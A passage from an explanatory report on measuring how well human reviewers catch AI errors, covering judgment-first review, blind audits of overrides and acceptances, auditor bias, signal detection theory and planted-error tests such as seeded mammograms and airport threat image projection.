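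Kokje and colleagues attribute the lower catch rate to cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake, so no disagreement prompted a second look. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw the AI's answer immediately would presumably have made many of the same mistakes. The figures are also uncertain, since each person saw only about three wrong predictions in each condition. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two ways of showing advice. People who answered first were 93.2% accurate, slightly better than the AI alone.

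In another part of the study, people chose whether to see the AI's prediction. They asked for it in 27% of cases and followed it more readily when they had asked, whether it was right or wrong. Letting them choose did not improve overall accuracy either. People probably asked for advice when they were unsure, which is also when they were least able to judge it.

### When the AI breaks down

A reviewer may matter most when a system that used to work starts to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether answering first would help in that situation (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 13 November 2026).

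They recruited 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the ten after that and 0% for the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording, while the other half answered first and could revise after seeing it.

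Final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for those who answered first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Because the AI was always wrong in this block and only two answers were possible, these figures are also catch rates.

The difference of about 12 points comes from 24 people in each group, and individual scores varied widely. The two groups' results changed in significantly different ways over the four blocks (*p* = 0.037), but the gap in the last block alone has a margin of error of about 14 points. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that answering first protects people against a failing AI, but it is too small to establish that answering first makes them more vulnerable.

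In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, to give participants another sign that something was wrong. So they cannot say how much of the result came from the mismatch and how much from the AI's wrong answers.

In the group that gave first answers, the accuracy of those answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so these participants could still classify heart sounds as well as before. But their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. From the second block on, their final answers were less accurate than their first answers, so the failing AI's advice had made their decisions worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the claim of 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

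Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and just over a third said so when asked directly whether they had noticed changes.

A record of first answers could have revealed the problem even though most of the participants did not raise the alarm. If a reviewer is right 80% of the time and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, her first answers will match a 90% accurate AI in 74% of cases. If the AI starts giving only wrong answers, the matches fall to 20%. A hospital could spot that drop without knowing the right diagnosis for any patient, although it would still have to find out whether the AI or the reviewer had changed. Judgment-first review can therefore be useful for measurement even where it does not help reviewers catch the AI's errors.

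### What the procedure costs and how it can mislead

Reviewers take longer when they have to answer twice. Schlicker and colleagues mention the extra diagnostic time as a drawback, but they also suggest that independent assessments may help physicians keep their skills. If a hospital bought an AI to save time, requiring reviewers to record their own judgment first on every scan may remove most of that saving.

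The hospital could instead ask for first answers on a random tenth of cases. Out of 1,000 scans, the example reviewer's first answer would differ from the AI's in about 23, enough for a rough estimate of the switch fraction. But she would be right and the AI wrong in only about four of those, so the hospital would need many months of data to estimate her relative self-reliance.

People may also anchor on their own first answer. A radiologist who has committed to "no bleed" may look for reasons to defend it. The participants who kept about 70% of their wrong answers about hotel reviews, even though the AI was right, may be an example. But they might have rejected the same advice if they had seen it from the start, and only a comparison between the two procedures could show that committing to an answer made them stubborn. In the face-matching experiment, that comparison suggested the opposite,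 since people who answered first rejected fewer right answers.

Reviewers can also defeat the procedure by entering a token first answer. A busy radiologist who knows that the AI's answer is coming may type "no bleed" for every scan and think about the scan only afterwards, if at all. Since most scans are clear, her first answers will usually match the AI's, and in the log it will look as if the two usually reach the same conclusion independently.

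Cohen's kappa is useful here because the reviewer answers before seeing the AI's answer, so she cannot have copied it. If she gives the same first answer on every case, kappa is 0. The hospital could also withhold the AI's answer on randomly chosen cases and act on her first answer alone, with a colleague checking it for safety. If she doesn't know which cases these are, she has a reason to take every first answer seriously.

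Even sincere first answers may not stay independent of the AI. After registering their plan, von Felten and colleagues realised that repeated use of an AI could change the answers people give before they see its advice, so they added the order of the cases to their analysis. Their participants had to distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever, and one version of the tool was trained on data with too many dengue cases. Someone who used such a tool for months may start to suspect dengue more often without being prompted. Her first answers would then match the AI's errors, and the log would record this as agreement without influence.

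The procedure also changes the work it measures. A reviewer who has to write down an answer will probably examine the case more closely than one who only has to click "accept". Her switch fraction describes how she behaves under judgment-first review, so if the hospital goes back to showing the AI's answer from the start, it can't assume that she will still adopt that answer in 87% of disagreements.

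### Estimating first answers that nobody recorded

In 2022, Tejeda and colleagues proposed a way to estimate reliance in recommendation-first review, where people don't record their own answer before seeing the AI's. Their statistical model treats the answer a person would have given alone as a hidden quantity and estimates how likely it was to be right, given the person's ability and the difficulty of the case. The model then estimates the tendency to follow the AI that best explains the final decisions.

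A simplified version with the reviewer from the example shows how this can work. Suppose the hospital gives her a random set of scans with no AI at all. Her answers there match 80% of the AI's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. In her normal work, where she sees the AI's answer at once, she accepts 98% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. If she never abandons an answer that already matches the AI's, the formula for the AI's pull gives:

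*right answers: 98% = 80% + 20% × d, so d = 0.90*

*wrong answers: 80% = 20% + 80% × d, so d = 0.75*

She gives way to the AI in 90% of the disagreements where it is right and 75% of those where it is wrong. Her relative AI reliance is therefore 0.90 and her relative self-reliance is 0.25. Judgment-first review produced the same values, but here she never recorded a first answer on a case where she had the AI's help. Even if the hospital did not know which answers were right, it could calculate her reliance level of 87% from her overall agreement with the AI, which is 97.1% when she has its help and 77% when she works alone.

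Tejeda and colleagues tested their model in two experiments. In one, people saw the AI's answer together with the problem. In the other, they answered first, so the researchers could directly observe when people switched. The model's estimates closely matched people's behaviour in both experiments.

The method needs unaided decisions from the same people on comparable cases, and it assumes that those decisions show what people would have thought in the assisted cases. If a radiologist searches harder without AI, her unaided answers will match a good AI more often than her own opinions do in daily work, and the model will underestimate how often she defers to the AI overall. For example, if the extra effort raised her unaided accuracy from 80% to 90%, the estimated reliance level would be 79% instead of 87%. The results are also averages, so the model can estimate that she follows three-quarters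 of the AI's wrong answers when she would have disagreed, but not whether she did so on a particular patient's scan.

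## Auditing a sample of overrides and acceptances

An ordinary log does not record which recommendations were wrong, but an organisation can find out for a sample of cases by asking experts to judge them afterwards. The longest record of such audits comes from hospitals, where drug-ordering software alerts doctors to possible mistakes, such as a dose that is too high or a drug the patient is allergic to. The doctor can then change the order, or override the alert and keep it.

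Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than a trained AI model, but the log has the same gap. Override rates are far higher than the 3% in the running example because an alert appears only when the software flags a problem with an order.

### Neglect in one hospital, good sense in another

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overridden alerts. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that auditors considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The type of alert explains only part of this spread, because even among warnings that two drugs interact badly, the appropriate share ranged from 0% to 95%.

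The 29.4% comes from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, the study of kidney-related alerts with the 78.2% override rate. Auditors read the patient records behind 289 of the overrides and judged only 85 appropriate. In most of those 85, the patient's kidney function had dipped briefly or was close to the alert's threshold.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, examined 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. Physicians overrode 355 of them (92.9%). But only 28 of the 382 alerts were clinically relevant, and the auditors considered 340 of the overrides justified.

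| Out of every 100 alerts | Kidney alerts | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| **Overridden, rightly** | 23 | 89 |
| **Overridden, wrongly** | 55 | 4 |
| **Followed, rightly** | Not audited | 3 |
| **Followed, wrongly** | Not audited | 2 |
| **Auditors could not decide** | None | 2 |

Whether an override is neglect or good sense depends on whether the alert was useful. About 7% of the alerts in the emergency department were useful, compared with at least 55% of the kidney alerts. The figures in both columns are rough because the kidney auditors sampled only prescribers who had received more than 20 alerts, and Park and colleagues chose 20 drugs because physicians often overrode their alerts.

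The emergency department's result is also less reassuring than it first appears, because physicians overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how, after enough false alarms, clinicians can start overriding alerts out of habit and miss the true warnings too. Hospitals have tried using AI to filter out useless alerts. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US patient-safety resource, the studies in one review reported fewer inappropriate alerts, but none had tested its system on outside data.

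The override rate is a poor guide to whether overrides are appropriate, even within one group of clinics. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* audited drug-interaction alerts at practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The kidney study covered the same three years and also took place at Harvard-affiliated practices. Prescribers overrode 60% of the interaction alerts, and auditors judged 338 of the 496 overrides they checked (68%) appropriate. Comparing individual prescribers does not help much either. In the kidney study, the most frequent overriders dismissed 95.0% of their alerts and the others in the sample dismissed 78.9%, but auditors judged similar shares of their overrides appropriate (28.4% and 31.6%).

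The reasons prescribers give are not much better evidence. In the kidney study, the most common reason was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and auditors accepted only 58 of those 180 overrides. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covered 4.2 million overrides in two Saudi hospitals. Physicians chose "no overridden reason selected" from the menu for 37.7% of them. They typed their own reason 13,461 times, and about two thirds of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

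Audits are much rarer than counts of overrides. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

### Why an audit has to include acceptances

Most audits of medication alerts examine only overrides. In the running example, suppose the reviewer makes 30 overrides and auditors find that all 30 were right. This shows that she made no false overrides, but it does not show how many errors she missed, because any errors she missed are among the 970 acceptances, which nobody has checked.

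*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) reports an audit of rejections made by a language model rather than a human reviewer. One model answered questions about heart disease, and another checked each claim against official guidelines and rejected those that conflicted with them. The researchers audited all 606 rejections and found that 284 of the rejected claims were false. They conclude that the checking cut false content by roughly a factor of ten.

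That figure leaves out false claims that the checker accepted. To estimate how many there were, Masimov and colleagues had a physician judge 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. The result suggests that about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, more than the 284 that the checker caught. By this estimate, the checker caught about 39% of false claims, but the sample is small enough that anything from 23% to 75% is plausible.

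### How to run a blind audit

An audit that can estimate the catch rate has six steps.

1. Define an override, an acceptance and a right answer before anyone looks at cases. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), the most common reason for overriding a blood-pressure alert was that the doctor would repeat the measurement, which postpones the decision and does not reject the advice. Acceptances can mislead too. Of the 182 alerts that Park and colleagues' log listed as not overridden, at least 155 turned out to be overrides, because the physician had ordered the same drug again within 48 hours.

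2. Draw random samples of both overrides and acceptances. If there are only 30 overrides, the auditors can examine them all. They can also sample some cases more heavily, as long as they record each case's chance of selection. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), which studies the oversight of clinical AI, sorts cases by system and by whether the original error was potentially unsafe, and takes at least two from each group where it can.

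3. Mix the cases together and hide both the AI's answer and the reviewer's. The reviewer's written reasons have to go as well, since they reveal the decision. Mixing matters because auditors who know that a batch contains only acceptances also know what the reviewer decided.

4. Have at least two experts judge each case, or a good share of the cases, separately. Measure how often they agree before they discuss their differences. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, ten annotators first rated the same 50 errors for this purpose.

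5. Compare the experts' answers with the AI's, and scale the results up to the whole log.

6. Only then show the auditors what the AI and the reviewer decided, so that they can work out what went wrong. *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging* follows this order. Reviewers first reread old scans blind. One of them then saw the original reports and sorted the misses into understandable ones and ones that the radiologist should have avoided.

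### From the sample to a catch rate

Suppose the auditors examine all 30 overrides and a random 200 of the 970 acceptances. They find that every override was right and that 4 of the 200 accepted recommendations were wrong.

| | In the log | Audited | Wrong recommendations found | Estimate for the whole log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overrides** | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Acceptances** | 970 | 200 | 4 | 19 |

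Four errors in 200 is 2%, and 2% of 970 is about 19 missed errors. The AI therefore made about 49 errors in all, and the reviewer caught 30 of them:

*catch rate = 30 ÷ (30 + 19) = 61%*

Without scaling, an auditor would count 34 wrong recommendations among the 230 audited cases, 30 of them caught, and report a catch rate of 88%. That rate is too high because each audited acceptance represents almost five cases in the log, while each audited override represents only itself.

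The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only four errors. The 95% interval, the range of true values that fit the sample reasonably well, runs from 0.8% to 5.0% of acceptances, which corresponds to 8 to 49 missed errors and a catch rate of 38% to 79%. This would rule out the inattentive reviewer from the start of the report, who caught 4% of errors, but it could not distinguish a mediocre reviewer from a good one. Auditing 400 acceptances and finding 8 errors would narrow the catch rate only to about 44% to 75%.

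The audit also estimates the AI's error rate on the organisation's own cases, here about 4.9%. The earlier calculations of final accuracy had to use an assumed rate.

Auditors can get more from the same effort by concentrating on cases where errors are likelier. Masimov and colleagues had another AI model reconsider 300 accepted claims. It agreed with 289 and disputed 11. The physician then judged 89 of the 289 and all 11 disputed claims, and found 2 errors in the larger group and 3 in the smaller. The estimate weights each group by its share of the 300:

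*(289 ÷ 300) × (2 ÷ 89) + (11 ÷ 300) × (3 ÷ 11) = 3.2%*

Without weights, five errors in 100 claims would have given 5%. (The paper warns that ignoring the weights would overstate the rate about threefold, but on its own figures the overstatement is about 1.6 times.)

An audit that finds no errors only sets an upper limit on the true error rate, roughly 3 divided by the number of cases audited. If 200 audited acceptances are all correct, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, and the 970 acceptances could then contain up to 15 errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) therefore recommends that before organisations stop reviewing a kind of task, they complete about 3/*q* audits without finding an error, where *q* is the highest error rate they would tolerate. For a rate of 0.5%, that means 600 audits without an error. When real errors are this rare, organisations can instead measure the catch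 rate by planting known errors among the cases.

### When the auditors make mistakes

The calculation treats the auditors' judgments as always correct, but auditors sometimes disagree with each other. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, Cohen's kappa for agreement between auditors ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. In Park and colleagues' study, it was only 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the physician had responded well.

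A low kappa can coexist with high raw agreement when nearly every case gets the same verdict. If two auditors each approve 92 of 100 responses and their kappa is 0.28, they agree on about 89. But an audit of oversight depends on the rare faults, and of the 8 responses that one auditor faults, the other faults only about 3.

Auditors' mistakes tend to make a good reviewer look worse. Suppose the auditors in the running example recognise every real error but also wrongly mark as errors 2% of the correct recommendations the reviewer accepted. They would report about 8 errors in the 200 acceptances instead of 4, and the estimated catch rate would fall from 61% to 44%.

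In *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard*, Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in a simulation of radiologists who misgraded 17% of scans. When a single, equally fallible colleague checked each scan and every disagreement counted as the radiologist's error, the measured error rate was typically 9.4 percentage points too high. Taking the majority view of three colleagues reduced the excess to about 3 points.

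Because three opinions on every case are expensive, Äijö and colleagues propose having three reviewers read only 300 scans, using their disagreements to estimate how often reviewers are mistaken, and using that estimate to correct the single reviews of the remaining scans. This brought the typical difference below one point. However, the researchers tested their own method in a simulation, and it may do less well with real radiologists, whose mistakes are harder to model.

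### When the auditors have seen the answer

An auditor who sees the AI's answer is doing recommendation-first review and faces the same anchoring risks as the original reviewer. She may feel more pressure to agree, because she can see that a colleague accepted the answer. If this makes her miss half of the errors she would otherwise have caught, she will find 2 in the sample of 200 instead of 4. The reviewer's estimated catch rate then rises from 61% to about 76% because the auditor has repeated the reviewer's mistakes.

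There is some evidence of this in radiology, where departments often have radiologists check a sample of each other's reports. According to *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, these routine checks find much less disagreement than blinded studies, in which the rate can reach 30% or more. Some observers attribute the gap to a reluctance to criticise colleagues. It may also arise because research studies include more abnormal scans, which give radiologists more to disagree about.

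Blinding is harder when the AI produces text. The physician in Masimov and colleagues' audit did not know the checker's verdicts but did read the claims, which another model had written in confident language. A reader might accept a slightly wrong threshold that they would never have written themselves. All five errors the physician found were this subtle, such as a heart rate of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. An auditor could avoid the problem by answering the question from the guideline before reading the claim, though this would take more time.

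If another AI replaces the human auditor, it may repeat the original checker's errors. When Masimov and colleagues gave a stronger model the same instructions and guideline passages as the checker, it upheld 113 of the 235 rejections that the human audit had found to be plain mistakes.

### When there is no agreed right answer

Alsaidan and colleagues had pharmacists assess 307 overridden alerts from the Saudi hospitals. The pharmacists judged that the software had followed its own rules in displaying 246 of them, and that physicians had been right to override 244. At least 183 alerts were therefore both correctly displayed and rightly overridden. For example, an allergy alert may correctly match the patient's record even though the patient has since taken the drug safely. An auditor who checked only whether the alert followed the software's rules would count such overrides as failures.

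*Under-reliance or misalignment* (Guerdan, Holstein and Wu, 2022) describes how an AI model usually predicts something that is easy to record, while the person deciding cares about something broader. Models that predict re-arrest tend to rate young defendants as high-risk, but judges sometimes release them because they consider young people less culpable. If an auditor scores these decisions by whether the defendant was re-arrested, a judge who had good reasons for the override will appear to rely on the AI too little.

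Their other example is a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. Social workers reported overriding it partly because they were trying to judge whether the child was in danger now. Training them to follow the tool more closely would improve their score but could make them worse at judging immediate danger. A broader aim does not justify every override, though, so auditors still have to check whether the person's reasons fitted the case.

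One remedy is to settle the criteria in advance. The auditors in the kidney study revised theirs until they agreed on more than 90% of 50 trial cases. Such agreement makes the audit consistent, but experts can also agree on a poor standard. Auditors can also repeat the analysis with different definitions of the right answer. *EduPanel* (2026) uses five definitions for its ratings of teaching videos.

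Auditors can also report disputed cases separately. Suppose they disagree about 6 of the 200 acceptances, in addition to the 4 clear errors. The estimated catch rate is still 61% if all 6 acceptances were correct, but falls to 38% if all 6 were wrong. An organisation that reports only the higher figure is counting every disputed case in its own favour without saying so.

### What auditors know afterwards

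Auditors may know how a case turned out, which can lead to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once one knows it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* summarises a study in which reviewers re-examined earlier mammograms of women with breast cancer. The reviewers identified signs of cancer in 41% when they read the mammograms blind, and in 75% when they knew what doctors had found later.

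The related *outcome bias* affects how people judge the quality of a decision. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, asked 62 supervisors to grade trainee doctors in six fictional cases. Each case had two versions, in which the trainee's reasoning was identical but the ending differed. Supervisors gave an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The pass mark is 6, so the ending alone moved the average from a pass to a fail.

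In an intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues describe, there were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries for every 100 medication-alert overrides that auditors judged inappropriate, compared with 2.7 for every 100 they judged appropriate. The difference suggests that the auditors' judgments track real danger, though outcome bias could account for some of it. If the auditors could see the injuries in the patients' records, they may have been quicker to judge those overrides inappropriate.

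A later biopsy may be the best evidence of whether the AI was wrong, so hiding every outcome would go too far. The auditors can use the biopsy to decide whether a recommendation was an error, which is all that the catch rate requires. Experts who know only what the reviewer knew at the time should separately judge whether a competent reviewer should have noticed the error. In the mammogram study, the blind figure of 41% is the fairer guide to what a radiologist could have seen.

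## Planting known errors to measure the catch rate

Auditors have to search many acceptances to find a few errors, so their estimate of the catch rate is imprecise. An organisation can avoid that search by placing recommendations it knows to be wrong among the real cases, without telling the reviewer which ones they are, and counting how many she overrides. If she overrides 12 of 20 such *seeded errors*, her measured catch rate is 60%.

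That figure means little without her false override rate, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *Signal detection theory* uses both rates to separate a person's ability to notice something from their readiness to report it.

### Skill and readiness to override

Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, explain signal detection theory as it applies to airport security officers, who decide within seconds whether a bag might contain a weapon. A reviewer of AI recommendations makes a similar decision, with some degree of doubt about each recommendation. Wrong recommendations raise more doubt on average, but some right ones look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The simplest version of the theory assumes that her levels of doubt about right and wrong recommendations form two overlapping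 bell curves of equal width.

Her *sensitivity*, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Her *criterion*, *c*, is the level of doubt at which she overrides. If she lowers it, she catches more errors but also overrides more right recommendations. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for people checking AI-assisted work:

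*d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)*

*c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]*

The function *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A *d′* of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A positive *c* means she is reluctant to override, and a negative *c* means she overrides readily.

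*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who watch AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Langer and colleagues say that oversight also requires effective intervention, which sensitivity and criterion do not measure.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The override rate mixes both of the reviewer's rates with the AI's own error rate:

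*override rate = AI error rate × catch rate + AI accuracy × false override rate*

Suppose two people review the 95% accurate AI. A perceptive reviewer catches 60% of its errors and overrides 5% of its right answers. A guessing reviewer catches 10% of its errors and overrides 7.63% of its right answers.

*perceptive reviewer: 5% × 60% + 95% × 5% = 7.75%*

*guessing reviewer: 5% × 10% + 95% × 7.63% = 7.75%*

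| Average per 1,000 cases | Perceptive reviewer | Guessing reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Override rate** | 7.75% | 7.75% |
| **Sensitivity (*d′*)** | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| **Criterion (*c*)** | 0.70 | 1.36 |
| **Errors stopped** | 30 | 5 |
| **Right recommendations overridden** | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| **Wrong final decisions** | 67.5 | 117.5 |

Both reviewers leave more wrong decisions than the 50 the AI would make alone. But if a missed error again counts ten times as much as a false override, the perceptive reviewer reduces the harm from 500 units to about 248, while the guessing reviewer raises it to about 523. With 20 seeded errors, the perceptive reviewer would catch about 12 and the guessing reviewer about 2, a large enough gap to tell them apart.

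The perceptive reviewer could also produce very different override rates without any change in skill. According to the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, she should override when her evidence is this many times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a right one:

*threshold = (AI accuracy ÷ AI error rate) × (cost of a false override ÷ cost of a missed error)*

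The threshold is 19 if a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, and 1.9 if a missed error is ten times as bad. In the table, her *d′* stays at 1.90 and only her criterion changes.

| Perceptive reviewer's aim | Catch rate | False override rate | Override rate | Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fewest wrong decisions** | 27% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 42 | 369 |
| **Present behaviour** | 60% | 5% | 7.75% | 67.5 | 248 |
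| **Least harm** | 73% | 9.9% | 13.1% | 108 | 229 |

If a manager asked her to be as accurate as possible, she would have to let through almost three quarters of the AI's errors.

Knowing whether the problem is discrimination or the criterion helps an organisation choose a remedy. Berger and colleagues applied a version of the model to people who had disagreed with an AI and then saw its advice, and found that they were poor at telling right advice from wrong and too reluctant to switch. On the averages given earlier (34% switched to right advice, 20% to wrong advice), *d′* is only about 0.4. In the hotel-review data, the AI was 87% accurate and people working alone were 51% accurate, so people could have improved their results a good deal just by following the AI more often. In a set of book reviews, the people and the AI were about equally accurate and the criterion was already close to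 neutral, so only better discrimination would have helped much.

Gaube and colleagues list three things a reviewer needs to detect a problem, and a lack of any of them could cause a low *d′*. If she doesn't have the relevant information, a hospital could give her access to earlier scans. If she has it but doesn't notice it, the hospital could provide a clearer screen, and if she notices it but misreads it, the hospital could train her better.

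*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses planted errors to study a similar question in AI overseers that read a record of how another system reached its recommendation. A long, rigorous-looking record might make errors harder to detect, which would lower *d′*, or it might make the overseers more doubtful, which would shift the criterion. Accuracy alone could not distinguish these effects.

The measure *d′* has a weakness of its own. Sterchi and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 31 professional screeners flagged bags normally and then under an instruction to flag them more readily. Their *d′* fell under that instruction, although their skill had presumably not changed. A likely reason is that some weapons are much harder to see than others, which makes the curve for dangerous bags wider than the curve for harmless ones. Wrong recommendations probably vary in the same way. Sterchi and colleagues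 recommend also calculating a measure that allows for this:

*dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false override rate)]*

*s* is the width of the curve for harmless bags divided by the width of the curve for dangerous ones, and they suggest a value of 0.5. Suppose the perceptive reviewer becomes more suspicious, and her catch rate rises to about 74% and her false override rate to 20%. Her *d′* falls from 1.9 to 1.5, as if she had lost skill, but her *dₐ* stays at about 1.36.

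### How to run the test

1. Choose errors that the AI could plausibly make. A blind audit is a good source, because it turns up errors the AI has really made. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, recommends changing exactly one fact in a verified case, since a change in tone or length could give the error away.

2. Add cases in which the recommendation is known to be right. They help to conceal the errors, and they show how often the reviewer objects without cause.

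3. Hide which cases are seeded and spread them thinly. Reviewers can agree to the programme in advance without knowing when a test case will come. Lavinda tested ChatGPT on chemistry results with five planted faults, and it found three when simply asked to evaluate the results. It found the other two after a message claimed that a teaching assistant had noticed something wrong. A hint that an error is present can therefore raise the measured catch rate.

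4. Make sure that no seeded recommendation can take effect. If the reviewer catches 12 of 20, she approves the other 8, and the software has to withdraw them before anyone treats a patient or refuses a loan on the strength of them. The organisation should also leave seeded cases out of its ordinary override rate.

5. Decide whether spotting the error is enough. In one of Lavinda's cases, ChatGPT recognised that a unit was wrong but then drew a wrong conclusion from the corrected figure.

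6. Report the catch rate with an interval. Catching 12 of 20 seeded errors fits a true rate of anywhere from 39% to 78%, and catching 60 of 100 narrows the range to about 50% to 69%. If the reviewer catches all of them or none, *d′* becomes infinite. The usual correction adds half a catch to the count and one case to the total, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

The ordinary log can give a better estimate of the false override rate than the seeded right cases. If the perceptive reviewer overrides 5 of 100 seeded right recommendations, her true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. But if the AI's error rate is known to be about 5% and her catch rate is between 39% and 78%, her 7.75% override rate implies a false override rate of about 4% to 6%.

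### Cancers hidden in a hospital's workload

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, ran such a test in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the daily work of 14 radiologists who had all consented. The researchers gave each case a fictitious name, number and history, and blocked any official interpretation of it. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report. None reported recognising an inserted case.

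The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months after the insertions ended, six of them read all 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory session of about three hours. They missed 12% of the same cancers. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

In the clinic, about 1% of mammograms showed cancer, including the inserted ones. Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses mainly to this rarity. They could not make cancer common in a real clinic, so the two settings also differed in other ways. But they argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the misses, because the radiologists should have tried harder when they believed the patients were real. The radiologists flagged 20% of healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance.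 On these figures, *d′* was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, and the radiologists were also more reluctant in the clinic to report a problem.

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the method routinely to audit radiologists, but evidence on each radiologist would build up slowly. In their test, each radiologist saw only about eight inserted cases, roughly half of them cancers, so the researchers had to treat the whole practice as a single reader.

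### Why rarity makes errors harder to catch

Laboratory experiments have repeatedly found the same effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of bags as when they appeared in 50%. In simple searches, some misses came from people pressing "absent" too quickly, and letting them correct their answers removed these misses. In harder searches, neither letting people correct their answers nor forcing them to search for longer helped.

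Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in the smartphone game Airport Scanner and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. The finding is relevant to an AI that makes few errors, because any particular kind of error will be rarer still.

Making targets more common for a while can reduce misses. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes agents who examined five sets of bags, only the fourth of which contained many banned objects. They detected banned objects at a higher rate in that set and continued to do better in the fifth, where the objects were rare again. But Chen and Howe note that such effects fade within a few dozen searches. In some of the earlier experiments, people also raised more false alarms and their *d′* stayed about the same, while in others *d′* improved.

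Chen and Howe tried a more lasting version, adding so many planted targets that 44% of images contained one. Participants knew about the plants and received feedback on them. With realistic tumour-like shapes, this produced more hits and more false alarms than having two people read every image, but no convincing gain in *d′*. The participants were not radiologists, so clinical staff might respond differently. An organisation that plants errors to train its reviewers should still check whether they get better at recognising errors or just become more willing to override.

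### Guns that exist only on the screen

Airports plant targets on a much larger scale. *Threat image projection* inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Many countries require it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that it makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback that their work otherwise lacks, and measures their catch rate. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum rate have to retrain and pass a test before they can return to screening.

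At one European airport, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners there to judge 600 of the images, and they found 34% unrealistic. Some guns seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay on top of a purse, where no terrorist would put them. The screeners found 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in trays unrealistic, but only 8% of those projected into bags.

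Unrealistic images are probably easier to catch than real threats, so the 88% catch rate is likely too high. If screeners had caught every unrealistic image, they would have caught about 82% of the rest. Even 82% is a good estimate for real threats only if the realistic images are as hard to spot as the weapons people actually try to smuggle. Riz à Porta and colleagues consider the scores more trustworthy for comparing screeners, because screeners who catch more projected threats also do better in a separate certification test.

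According to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*, US airport security failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items in an internal government test in 2015. The gap between that result and the 88% shows why an airport should not treat its projected-image score as the chance of stopping a real weapon. The gap does not measure how much projected images overstate screeners' catch rate, because the US test took place in another country and under different conditions.

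### Planted errors in AI-written work

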